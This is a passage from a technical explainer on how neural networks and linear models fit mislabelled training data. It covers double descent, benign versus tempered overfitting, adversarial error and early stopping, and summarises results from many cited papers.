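At exactly 1,000 features, there is normally just one exact fit. Some combinations of features barely vary in the training data, so matching label errors along them requires very large weights, which distort predictions on new inputs. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes the fitted curve at this feature count as wiggling a lot between training points. With more features, the student can fit the same points more smoothly and with a smaller weight norm.

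In the pattern called double descent, test error first falls as the model grows and captures more of the truth, then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all its labels, and then falls again. Label noise adds test error in proportion to σ², the variance of the label errors, including at the peak. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the pattern precisely for both ordinary linear features and features from a random one-layer neural network. Wilson shows it in both a linear model and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and argues that it is not special to deep learning.

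Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues ran the classic experiments on networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained versions of ResNet-18, from very narrow up to the standard width, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In some runs, they replaced up to 20% of the labels with random wrong ones. Training lasted 4,000 passes over the data, long enough for the wider networks to fit nearly all the labels.

With the original labels, test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold and then kept falling. Adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak. It also moved the peak towards wider networks, because a network needs more capacity to fit random labels. Past the peak, test error fell again even though the networks were fitting the wrong labels. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) later reported that the peak rose and shifted in the same way for ResNet-18 with 10% and 20%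 wrong labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues give the same intuition as in the linear case. At the threshold, effectively only one network fits the data, and forcing it to fit wrong labels ruins its overall structure. Larger networks can fit the labels in many ways, and training finds one that fits the wrong labels without ruining that structure. Combining several separately trained networks helped considerably near the threshold, as expected if variance causes the damage there. They also found that some small translation models did worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because the larger dataset brought them closer to their threshold.

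Few practitioners will see such a peak today. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it should not appear under common practices such as early stopping, which ends training before the model has fitted all the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues had already noted that stopping at the best moment usually removes the peak, although they found one exception. The experiments still show how wrong labels affect a model with just enough capacity to fit them.

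The second descent in test loss may not continue as networks get wider. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* that with enough label noise relative to the number of examples, test loss rises again at large widths, so medium-sized networks do best. In some experiments, 20% wrong labels were enough to cause this. More examples reduced the effect, while stronger penalties on large weights made it more visible because they helped medium-sized networks most.

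Their theory doesn't contradict Bartlett and colleagues, because it concerns a network that computes a linear function of fixed input features, with far more examples than features. This network cannot fit every label, and extra width gives it no new weak directions. The results on real image networks are harder to reconcile with the idea that greater width always helps. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) also qualifies that idea, since overparameterized models had the lowest error in its experiments as long as the noise was not too large.

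### What has been proved for neural networks

Many proofs about classifiers assume inputs of the form *x* = *yμ* + *ξ*, where *y* is the true class (−1 or +1), *μ* is a signal shared by all examples and *ξ* is random variation unique to each one. When the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples, the *ξ* vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The student can then learn *μ* from the correctly labelled majority and fit each wrong label using that example's own *ξ*, just as it used the 10,000 weak features earlier.

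Whether fitting wrong labels is harmless also depends on how far a model's parameters outnumber its training examples. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied linear classifiers whose parameters outnumber the examples only by a fixed ratio. They prove that with randomly flipped labels, such a classifier's error on new inputs never falls below a positive constant, no matter how large the dataset. Earlier proofs of harmless fitting had assumed that the number of parameters grows faster than the number of examples. They also trained ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Wider networks were more accurate at the end of training, but their best accuracy at any point during training was about the same, so width reduced the harm done by fitting the wrong labels.

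Noisier labels also require a stronger signal. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves that a classifier can fit flipped labels without harm to its predictions when a share *η* of the labels is flipped, provided that the signal exceeds a threshold that includes the factor 1/(1 − 2*η*). That factor grows without bound as *η* approaches 50%, which is also the limit for majority votes between two classes.

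Recent papers extend such proofs to very small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) analyses a single attention layer followed by a linear layer, trained on inputs that each have a signal part and a noise part, with some labels flipped. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the model learns the signal before training converges, and the overfitting is benign. If the signal is too weak, the model learns the noise instead, and the overfitting is harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for image transformers trained on deliberately altered inputs, under conditions on the signal-to-noise ratio and the size of the alterations.

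Transformers can also learn from labelled examples in their prompt without changing their weights. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tested this with wrong labels among the examples. In nearly every configuration, the model could reproduce the wrong labels and still classify a new input correctly. But when the labels of the new inputs were also noisy, performance could collapse in higher dimensions unless the signal was strong enough.

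These guarantees apply to a narrow range of cases. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns inputs with many more dimensions than there are examples. In practice, the number of dimensions usually stays fixed as the dataset grows. A photograph of a given size has the same number of pixels whether the dataset contains a thousand photographs or a billion. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) studied that case in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* and found that networks trained to fit every label exactly typically retain some extra error. The next section discusses this error.

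Theoretical and experimental results also conflict on whether fitting wrong labels is ever as good as stopping earlier. According to *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), theorists studying shallow networks have concluded that fitting the noise eventually hurts. In the paper's own experiments, large, deep image networks performed best after memorizing all the random labels. But those labels were on pictures of cars, while the test pictures showed cats and dogs. Memorized errors about cars would probably do more damage to predictions about other cars.

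### Small changes that bring the errors back

The weak features cancel on a new message because their signs there are unrelated to their signs in the mislabelled one. But someone who deliberately changes the input can make the signs match, so the features no longer cancel.

Suppose the student with 10,000 weak features has fitted 100 wrong labels, each of which shifted every weak weight up or down by 0.0002. The shifts partly cancel, leaving each weight higher or lower by about 0.0016 on average. On an ordinary new message, these changes typically move the answer by about 0.2, too little to turn a complaint into praise. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift every weak feature by 0.1 in the direction that raises the answer. The answer then rises by 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.0016 = 1.6, enough to move a complaint from −1 to +0.6.

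An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, and the adversarial error is the share of inputs for which some small alteration produces a wrong answer. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that fitting random label errors can make this share very large for any kind of student. Suppose the inputs form 100 equally common clusters, each of radius *ρ* and with a single true class, and 1% of the labels are flipped. By the paper's formula, about 76,000 training examples give at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled example. Every input then lies within 2*ρ* of a point where an interpolating student gives the wrong answer. An attacker who can move inputs that far can make the student fail on all of them, even if its ordinary test error is close to zero.

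The proof does not depend on the number of parameters, so the result also holds for a larger student if it fits every label. More data make the problem worse, because they put mislabelled examples in more places. But the result is worrying only when the clusters are compact enough that a move of 2*ρ* counts as a small change.

To test the idea, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the images in each class were too alike for the network to fit the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network fitted every label. Over a range of flip rates, its test error stayed near zero while its adversarial error rose sharply. On the full MNIST digits, adversarial error also grew much faster than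 test error as they added wrong labels.

Adversarial training, which trains the student on altered inputs, can make the student fit fewer wrong labels. When 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images were given random labels, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set. An adversarially trained one missed 997 examples, 994 of which had random labels, so it must still have fitted most of the roughly 8,000 labels that were actually wrong.

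*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that in linear regression, fitting noise without harming ordinary predictions can still make the adversarial error extremely large, even when the true function is robust. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) show in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal ordinary and adversarial error if the attacker can make only moderate changes.

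### Errors that depend on the input

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers label errors that are independent of the input and average to zero. It allows the spread of the errors to vary somewhat, but at every input the average label must equal the prediction of the best weights, *θ*\*:

E[*y* | *x*] = *x*<sup>T</sup>*θ*\*

Here *y* is the label the student receives, and *θ*\* is the set of weights that best predicts those labels. If raters mark every sarcastic complaint as praise, the average label for such messages is +1, and *θ*\* predicts +1. By this definition, the labels contain no error. The student's excess error can therefore shrink to zero while it still classifies the kettle message as praise. Adding a million weak directions would not change this, because only deviations from the average label spread into them.

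Labeling errors that all go in the same direction cause a milder version of the problem. If 5% of complaints get the label "neutral" and the rest are correct, their average label is −0.95. A student that learns this average exactly is slightly wrong on every complaint, although rounding its prediction to the nearest class still gives the right answer.

Nikolaou's measure of how much noise reaches new predictions also misses the sarcasm error, because it tracks only how much a student's answers vary from one sample of labels to the next, and this error is the same in every sample.

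Some guarantees cover errors that depend on the input. *Deep lifts* (2026) allows an adversary to see all the training inputs and then choose which labels to corrupt, with a limit on how far each label can move. Its error bound for deep networks has a floor proportional to the share of corrupted labels, so it does not guarantee that the harm disappears with more data.

Whether an error behaves like noise also depends on what the student can learn. Suppose a software bug mislabels messages according to a scrambled code computed from their text. The text would fully determine the errors, but no realistic student could learn the rule. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that such pseudorandom errors would produce the same double descent as truly random ones. The raters' rule about sarcasm is much easier to learn, especially for a pretrained student that already represents sarcastic messages as similar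 to one another.

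## When fitted errors reappear on new inputs

Nearest-neighbour classification is a simple example of how fitting errors differs from averaging them. The student stores every training example and labels a new message by looking up the most similar stored messages. Suppose it has to tell complaints from other messages, and labelling mistakes have flipped 20% of the training labels at random.

One version copies the label of the most similar example. It interpolates, because the example most similar to a training message is that message. On new messages, the label it copies is wrong 20% of the time. Another version takes a majority vote among the 11 most similar examples. By the earlier formula for majority votes, it is wrong on about 1.2% of new messages. It does not interpolate, because the neighbours of a mislabelled message usually outvote its label.

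Both figures assume that the neighbours share the new message's true label, which becomes more plausible as the dataset grows and the neighbours get closer. More data do not otherwise help the copying student, because even if its nearest example is almost identical to the new message, the label is still wrong one time in five. The voting student's error rate also stays at 1.2% unless the number of votes grows with the dataset.

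If the test labels also contain 20% random errors, the copying student's rate of disagreement with them rises to 32%. The student's label and the test label differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A perfect student would disagree with 20% of the test labels.

### Three regimes of overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify students by the value their test error approaches as the training set grows without limit. The student's size may grow with the data.

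| Regime | Squared error in regression | Share of wrong answers with *K* classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | The lowest possible |
| Tempered | Higher, but finite | Higher, but below 1 − 1/*K* |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/*K*, as with random guessing |

A noise profile shows which regime a student is in by plotting its test error against the share of wrong training labels, using datasets as large as practical. With two classes, the copying student's profile is a straight line of slope one, because 10% wrong labels produce 10% errors and 20% produce 20%. A benign profile stays flat at the lowest possible error.

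They also worked out what determines the regime in kernel regression, which predicts a new label from a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on a similarity function called the kernel. This is equivalent to linear regression on features that the kernel defines implicitly, and the kernel's eigenvalues *λ*<sub>i</sub> correspond to the variances of the directions in the previous section. After an exact fit to *n* labels, each direction has a "learnability" between 0 and 1:

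*L*<sub>i</sub> = *λ*<sub>i</sub>/(*λ*<sub>i</sub> + *κ*), with *κ* chosen so that all the *L*<sub>i</sub> add up to *n*

In large datasets, the test error approaches the noise variance σ² times a multiplier:

*n*/(*n* − Σ*L*<sub>i</sub>²)

The multiplier can't go below 1, because the test labels are noisy too. If 1,000 labels spread evenly over 100,000 directions, each learnability is 0.01, the squares add up to 10, and the multiplier is 1.01. But if 900 directions have a learnability of 1 and the remaining 100 units of learnability are spread thinly over the other directions, the squares add up to about 900 and the multiplier is about 10.

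How quickly the eigenvalues fall determines what happens to the multiplier as the data grow:

| Eigenvalues | Limit of the multiplier | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(*i* log<sup>*α*</sup> *i*), with *α* > 1 | 1 | Benign |
| *i*<sup>−*α*</sup>, with *α* > 1 | *α* | Tempered |
| Falling at least as fast as *i*<sup>−log *i*</sup> | Infinite | Catastrophic |

A fixed penalty on large weights makes the result benign in every row, but the student no longer fits every label. The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. In simulations with power-law eigenvalues, the error was close to the predicted *α*σ².

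Overfitting with the Gaussian kernel, a common choice, is catastrophic without a penalty. The Laplace kernel has *α* = 1 + 1/*d* for inputs with *d* dimensions, so the extra error is σ²/*d*. That is as large as the noise in one dimension and a tenth as large in ten. Under certain conditions, training an infinitely wide network of a standard type is equivalent to kernel regression with the same rate of decay as the Laplace kernel. Infinite width alone therefore does not make overfitting benign.

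Mallinar and colleagues also measured noise profiles for ordinary networks. They trained Wide ResNets to fit every label in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). As the training set grew, the profile settled on a rising curve. The same happened with all ten classes, and even with a small network that only had to give the same answer to every input. On photographs of house numbers showing 0 or 1, the profile of fully trained networks was roughly a line of slope one, like the copying student's. Networks that stopped training at the best moment approached zero error on the same task, even with many wrong labels. All these datasets were moderate in size, and the paper leaves large-scale tests to future work.

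### Networks that reproduce the error rate

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set as cats. A ResNet trained to fit every label then classified about 30% of the test dogs as cats, while its predictions for the other classes were largely unaffected.

A network can reproduce errors specific to one group even when no label identifies that group. In another experiment, the only labels were "animal" and "object", and 30% of the cats were labeled "object", which made only 3% of all training labels wrong. The trained network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects but made few such errors on other animals.

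The proposed general rule applies to any grouping of the inputs that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples. Within each group, an interpolating network will give each answer about as often as the training labels did. The rule held for several kinds of student model, including decision trees that classify DNA sequences. In one test, each CIFAR-10 class kept 50% of its correct labels and had 20% and 30% changed to two other classes, and the network's errors on new images followed the same pattern. A simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs even with correct labels did not confine its errors to cats.

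A student that averaged would have called every dog a dog, because 70% of the training dogs were labelled "dog". An interpolating network can't treat all dogs alike, because it has to fit the different labels of individual training dogs. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that its predictions are local, as in nearest-neighbour classification. A new dog would then get the label of the training dogs it most resembles, which is "cat" for about 30% of new dogs. They prove that this pattern holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers under mild conditions, but it remains a conjecture for networks.

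An interpolating network therefore acts as if it picked a label at random from those given to similar inputs, even when it outputs only its most probable answer.

This behaviour has an advantage when most of a group's labels are wrong. If 70% of dogs are labelled "cat", a student that gives the most common label calls every dog a cat. Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of mislabelled images in one class from 0 to 100%, and the network's error rate stayed close to that share. If a few of the company's raters did catch sarcasm, an interpolating student might likewise label some sarcastic messages correctly, while an averaging student would get them all wrong.

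Combining many networks can average out label errors. If each network is trained on its own sample of labels and has a 30% chance of classifying a particular dog as a cat, the majority vote will nearly always be "dog". Nakkiran and Bansal found that such ensembles came much closer to the best possible classifier. This fits Nikolaou's result that a random forest repeated far less noise than a single decision tree. But networks trained on the same labels also share their errors. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) shows for a linear model that averaging any number of models trained on the same labels leaves part of the effect of label noise.

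Stopping training earlier can also reduce the errors that reappear on new inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal compared a network's answers on training and test images throughout training. Early on, the network fitted few of the wrong labels and made few of the corresponding errors on test images. Both then increased together. In a kernel method, strengthening the penalty on large weights reduced both together. The next section explains why training tends to fit the correct labels first.

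### When parameters barely outnumber examples

Wen and colleagues developed the previous section's proof about a fixed ratio of parameters to examples to explain a difference between two image datasets. A ResNet-18 could fit all of CIFAR-10 without getting worse on new images. But when they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 500 passes, instead of the usual 90, its loss on new images rose as it fitted more of the training set.

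ImageNet has more than a million training images, and the networks have on the order of ten million parameters. That is roughly ten parameters per image, compared with about 200 on CIFAR-10. ImageNet also contains many wrong labels, as well as images that could reasonably carry several labels. In the linear classifier that Wen and colleagues analyse, the failure requires both a low ratio and label noise. With correct labels, the error of the fully trained classifier shrinks to zero as the data grow. With a share *ρ* of flipped labels and *r* parameters per example, it is at least the smaller of 2.3% and

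(*ρ*/(*cr*)) e<sup>−*cr*/*ρ*</sup>

where *c* is a constant. This floor falls quickly as *r* increases.

They tested each ingredient separately on CIFAR-10. When they flipped between 10% and 60% of the labels, ResNet-18's accuracy on new images first rose and then dropped sharply, and the drop was larger at higher noise levels. Widening the network at 20% noise made the drop smaller. A small transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences, also overfitted badly. Predicting the next word resembles learning from noisy labels because the same beginning can have many correct continuations.

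The control experiments support the explanation but don't show that label noise caused the ImageNet result, because the two datasets also differ in the number and difficulty of their classes. The ImageNet evidence is also mainly a rise in loss, which overconfidence can cause without any increase in wrong answers.

Having many parameters per example is not enough to make fitting harmless either. The Wide ResNet that repeated the 30% error rate on cats has about 36 million parameters, or about 700 per training image. As in the linear examples, the parameter count does not measure how many weak directions the errors can spread over.

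### Small networks and typical networks

The copying student's error rate also appears in proofs about deep networks. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, studied networks with at least 16 layers and weights of 0 or 1. They considered two networks that fit every label, the one with the fewest weights and one picked at random from all that fit. With random label errors at rate *ε*, both disagree with new noisy labels at a rate that approaches 2*ε*(1 − *ε*), and their error rate against the truth approaches *ε*.

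Counting bits helps explain why the smallest network that fits the wrong labels repeats errors on new inputs, even though simplicity is supposed to help generalization. Suppose there are a million training inputs, each with 100 yes/no features, and 20% of their labels are flipped. A list of exactly those 200,000 inputs takes about 17 million bits. But the network only has to identify which training inputs have flipped labels, and it may do anything on other inputs. A rule that flips the labels of about a fifth of all possible inputs, including the right ones in the training set, needs only about 722,000 bits. This shorter rule also flips the labels of about a fifth of new inputs, so a network that repeats errors can be much smaller than one that confines them to the training set.

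Harel and colleagues construct a network that stores the flips almost this efficiently. They use the same construction to bound the error of a randomly chosen network. That network may have many more weights than there are examples, but its number of neurons must be small compared with the number of examples. The bound does not cover the networks that gradient descent finds.

They prove only an upper limit on the disagreement with new labels from the same supervisor when label errors may depend on the input. The limit is 1 − *ε*<sup>*ε*</sup>(1 − *ε*)<sup>1−*ε*</sup>, or about 39% at *ε* = 20%, compared with 32% for random errors. A student that copied the raters' sarcasm errors perfectly would score well by this measure because its answers would match theirs.

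### The number of input dimensions

Whether a network repeats wrong labels on new inputs also depends on how far apart the training examples are. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) isolate this effect with a task where the correct answer is always +1 and a share *p* of the labels is flipped to −1. They analyse networks with one hidden layer, trained long enough to fit every label.

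If each input is a single number, the training points lie along a line. Wherever five consecutive points are all mislabelled −1, the network must output −1 throughout at least one of the gaps between them. More data add more such runs, so the network always gets a share of new inputs wrong. Under a stronger assumption about where training ends, this share is proportional to *p*. Once the network is wide enough to fit the labels, extra width does not reduce this share.

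In high dimensions, the examples are nearly perpendicular, so fitting one wrong label barely affects the answers elsewhere. Kornowski and colleagues prove that the error then falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that number grows fast enough with the dataset. In their experiments, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign between these extremes. Even on this simple task, overfitting can be catastrophic if the network lacks bias terms, the constants that neurons add to their inputs.

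*Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) reports that earlier proofs of benign overfitting in shallow networks typically needed at least on the order of *n*² log *n* dimensions for *n* examples. It reduces the requirement to the order of *n* and proves both harmful and benign cases. CIFAR-10 does not meet even this weaker requirement, because it has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image. Harel and colleagues' proofs cover datasets with many more examples than dimensions, which is closer to ordinary practice, and they show that overfitting is tempered there.

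### More parameters with the same data

Adding parameters reduced the harm from fitted errors in some of these experiments and made no difference in Kornowski and colleagues' one-dimensional case. Xue and colleagues found that it can also increase the harm when networks are very wide. Their experiments included vision transformers and photographs of cars with real labelling errors. Penalties on large weights and training methods designed to resist label noise both increased the disadvantage of the widest networks. Holding a random share of a wide network's weights fixed during training often helped. *Deep lifts* proves an upper limit on the error from corrupted labels that rises as the student gets wider, but this does not show that wider students do worse.

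Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, show that a large network can learn the correct rule even when its answers are poor. They trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained on half of all possible sums, each appearing once, and gave a chosen share of them random wrong labels. Among networks large enough to fit every label, wider ones were generally more accurate on new sums, though the improvement levelled off with some types of neuron.

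When 80% of the labels were wrong, the network got many new sums wrong. Each neuron's weights formed a wave across the numbers 0 to 112, mixed with smaller irregularities. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, accuracy on new sums became almost perfect. The parts they removed held most of the memorized wrong answers. So the network had combined the correct labels into a rule, but fitting the wrong ones obscured it. They could recover the rule because they already knew what form it should take. A more general method, which divided whole neurons into two groups, recovered less.

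Language models sometimes apply the correct rule to new problems without such help. In the experiment by Du and colleagues described earlier, models were trained on addition problems, 5% of which had false answers. They fitted those answers and still solved nearly all new problems. If they had followed the pattern of the mislabelled dogs, about 5% of their new answers would have been wrong. Du and colleagues found that the models kept computing correct intermediate results even for the sums whose false answers they had memorized, and that disrupting these computations also disrupted the memorized answers. The false answers apparently relied on small changes to how existing neurons responded, added on top of ordinary addition.

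This is a counterexample to the idea that interpolating networks always reproduce the error rate of their labels. Nakkiran and Bansal had acknowledged that they did not know exactly which tasks and networks their rule covers. Addition may be a favourable case because one short procedure gives every correct answer, whereas no comparably short procedure tells dogs from cats.

### More data with the same model

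If a student's parameter count stays fixed while its dataset grows, the dataset will eventually contain more wrong labels than the student can fit. The student then has to pool labels across examples, as in the experiments with massive label noise. The student may pass through the double-descent peak before that point, where more data can make it worse. Mallinar and colleagues' noise profiles instead describe networks that fit every label however large the dataset gets.

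In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a vision transformer of fixed size on progressively larger parts of ImageNet. The table compares its accuracy with correct labels and with half of the labels wrong.

| Training data | Correct labels | Half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| 100 classes | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| 1,000 classes, 1.28 million images | 73.8% | 74.8% |

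The harm disappeared on the full dataset, but the amount of data was not the only change. The full dataset has 1,000 classes, so random errors are spread over many more wrong answers. The noisy runs also used twice as much computation, which probably explains their slight improvement, although training on the full dataset remained robust in a separate test that fixed the amount of computation. Peng and Jin also inserted the errors dynamically during training. If an image's label could change from one pass to the next, the network could not simply memorize it.

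They also trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or more than 70 tokens per parameter, which is too many for the model to memorize them all. When half of the tokens it was trained to predict were random, its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. A model that had learned the noisy labels' probabilities exactly would give each true token about half its correct probability. This would raise the loss by log 2, or 0.69, which is nearly all of the observed increase of 0.72. The model had apparently learned the language about as well as it did without the noise, but its predicted probabilities still reflected the noise.

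Image generators did much worse because they have to sample. Peng and Jin trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images, to produce pictures of a requested CIFAR-10 class. With correct labels, a separate classifier recognized the requested class in 94% of the pictures. This fell to 58% with a third of the labels wrong and 41% with half wrong. If half of the training pictures labelled "cat" show something else, about half of the "cat" pictures from a generator that reproduces them faithfully will too.

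## What training fits first and how much a model can store

A network that eventually fits every wrong label often answers those examples correctly earlier in training. Linear regression shows why this happens and when it gives no protection against the wrong labels.

### Strong directions before weak ones

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let the residual *r* be the list of differences between the training labels and the student's current answers. With squared error, the residual on each example changes the answers on the others in proportion to how similar their inputs are:

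d*r*/d*t* = −*Kr*

Here *t* is training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and *K* = *XX*<sup>T</sup> is the table of similarities between training inputs. For certain patterns of residuals, multiplying by *K* only rescales the pattern by a number *λ*. These patterns correspond to the strong and weak directions of the earlier sections, and every residual is a sum of them. Along each one, the equation has a simple solution:

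*r*<sub>λ</sub>(*t*) = *r*<sub>λ</sub>(0) e<sup>−*λt*</sup>

The student has therefore fitted a share 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup> of that part of the labels by time *t*. At *t* = 5, it has fitted 99% of a direction with *λ* = 1 and about 5% of one with *λ* = 0.01. The second direction reaches 99% only at about *t* = 460.

Suppose the company's training set contains 100 complaints about late deliveries, and any two are half as similar to each other as each is to itself. If all 100 residuals are equal, each complaint gets a push of 1 from itself and 0.5 from each of the other 99, so *λ* = 50.5. If the residuals sum to zero, the other 99 together cancel half of each complaint's own push, so *λ* = 0.5. Only the ratio of about 100 matters, so we can choose the unit of time to make the two values of *λ* roughly 1 and 0.01.

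If complaints are coded as −1 and everything else as +1, and 20 of the 100 labels are wrong, the average label is −0.6. Each label is this common part plus a leftover, which is −0.4 for a correct label and +1.6 for a wrong one. The common part lies in the strong direction and the leftovers in weak ones. At *t* = 5, the student's answer on a mislabelled complaint is about −0.60 + 0.08 = −0.52, so it still calls the message a complaint. That answer turns positive only around *t* = 47, and until then the student is right about all 100 messages.

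The common part is strong because many similar messages share it, whether or not their labels are right. If the 100 messages are sarcastic complaints all labeled "praise", every label is +1 and there are no leftovers, so the whole error lies in the strong direction and the student has fitted 99% of it by *t* = 5. Correct labels can also be slow to learn. If one of the 100 delivery messages is really a compliment and is labeled correctly, the student classifies it as a complaint until about *t* = 68. Stopping at *t* = 5 would keep the student from learning misplaced clicks, but it would also leave the compliment misclassified and the sarcasm error in place.

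In a neural network, the similarities between examples change during training, so the formula is only a guide to what the network will fit first.

### The case for stopping early

*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes an influential 2017 demonstration by Arpit and colleagues, in which neural networks trained on partly shuffled labels first got better at predicting true labels, then got worse as they fitted the shuffled ones. In 2020, Li and colleagues proved that early stopping can make overparameterized networks robust to label noise, and found that a network's weights have to move far from their starting values to fit the noisy labels.

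*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) credits a study by Liu and colleagues, also from 2020, with identifying this "early-learning" phenomenon. It also describes a 2022 study in which Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, by training it further on a specific task with noisy labels. BERT went through an initial fit, a settling period and then memorization.

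Du and colleagues saw the same order in the addition experiment described earlier. By step 4,000, their model gave the true first digit for nearly 100% of the training sums that had false answers, although it had never seen their true answers. It began to memorize the false answers only after step 5,000.

A network can fit wrong labels without losing what it learned first. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on partly shuffled labels, then tried to recover the true classes from the networks' internal layers. They grouped each layer's outputs by training label, wrong labels included, and found the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each group. They then assigned each new image to the class whose directions were closest in angle to the image's output at that layer. In the most favourable case with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this classifier was 2.2 times as accurate as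 the network itself. However, they trained the networks without common safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout, so the networks' own accuracy was low.

### When full training is better

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* works out exactly when stopping early helps in a simplified setting. Each training label either follows a linear rule or, with probability *ε*, is set by a coin flip. Half of the coin flips give the correct label, so a fraction *ε*/2 of the labels is wrong.

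The student is a kernel method whose similarity function has two parts. A linear part of strength *A* can learn the rule. A nonlinear part of strength *B* makes each example similar mainly to itself, which lets the student fit the coin flips. With many examples and many input dimensions, stopping before every label fits helps exactly when

*A*/*B* > 1/(π/(2(1 − *ε*)²) − 1)

The threshold is about 1.06 when 10% of the labels are coin flips, 0.69 at 20% and 0.30 at 40%, so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. The number of training examples per dimension affects how much early stopping helps but doesn't affect the threshold.

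The nonlinear part acts like a penalty on large weights, as the many weak directions did in the linear examples. When *A*/*B* is above the threshold, this built-in penalty is too small, and the student eventually fits too much noise. Below the threshold, the penalty is larger than necessary, so test error falls throughout training but ends higher than it would with a better kernel. A kernel exactly at the threshold, trained until it fits every label, has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

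When *A*/*B* is too high, training to the end with the right explicit penalty gives a lower error than stopping early, even at the best time. Stopping at time *t* keeps a share 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup> of each direction, while a penalty keeps *λ*/(*λ* + penalty), and only the second share varies with *λ* in the ideal way for this problem.

The benefit of stopping training early can be small. For a kernel with *A*/*B* of about 0.53, it helps only when more than 26% of the labels are set by coin flips, and the paper's map of this case marks gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

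In the paper's image experiment, the training set had 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars, with each car labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. Late in training, small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the car labels. This decline essentially disappeared in larger, deeper networks.

The paper then repeated the experiment with coin-flip labels on some of the cats and dogs instead of the cars. At the two larger network sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Some of them got visibly worse afterwards, though less than the shallow ones. With a more standard training recipe that included randomly cropping and flipping images, all five architectures stayed close to their best test error.

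These comparisons are between earlier and later points in the same training run, so they do not show that the wrong labels were harmless. The level at which test error settled varied substantially with the share of random labels and the size of the training set.

The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Wen and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 lost accuracy sharply late in training on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels. Their network probably didn't lose accuracy because it had too few parameters. It had about 200 per image, and deep networks with only about 100 per image showed almost no late decline in the car experiment. The amount of noise doesn't obviously explain the difference either, since up to 80% of the labels in one set of car experiments were chosen at random. Wen and colleagues used ten classes instead of two and far more images, but neither study tests whether those differences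 matter.

### Arithmetic networks that fit wrong labels first

At the start of training, Liu and Lu's networks for addition with remainders fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones, the opposite of the usual order. This happened with several training methods, whether or not the network was large enough to fit all the labels. Wider networks memorized faster, and the gap between wrong and correct labels was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

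Liu and Lu attribute the effect to their use of full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. The correct and wrong labels pull the weights in partly conflicting directions, but there are fewer wrong labels, and each gets a larger share of the early progress. With small batches, each step uses a different set of wrong labels, so this advantage should weaken or disappear.

The task itself probably contributes. For example, 3 + 5 = 8 is the only correct sum starting with 3 or ending with 5 that has the answer 8, so the most similar training examples all push the score for 8 down. If 3 + 5 is mislabeled as 20, correct examples such as 3 + 17 = 20 and 15 + 5 = 20 push the score for 20 up. Early in training, the network pools labels across similar inputs, as in the delivery example, but here similar inputs have different correct answers. This would also explain why the gap grew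 when more of the surrounding labels were correct.

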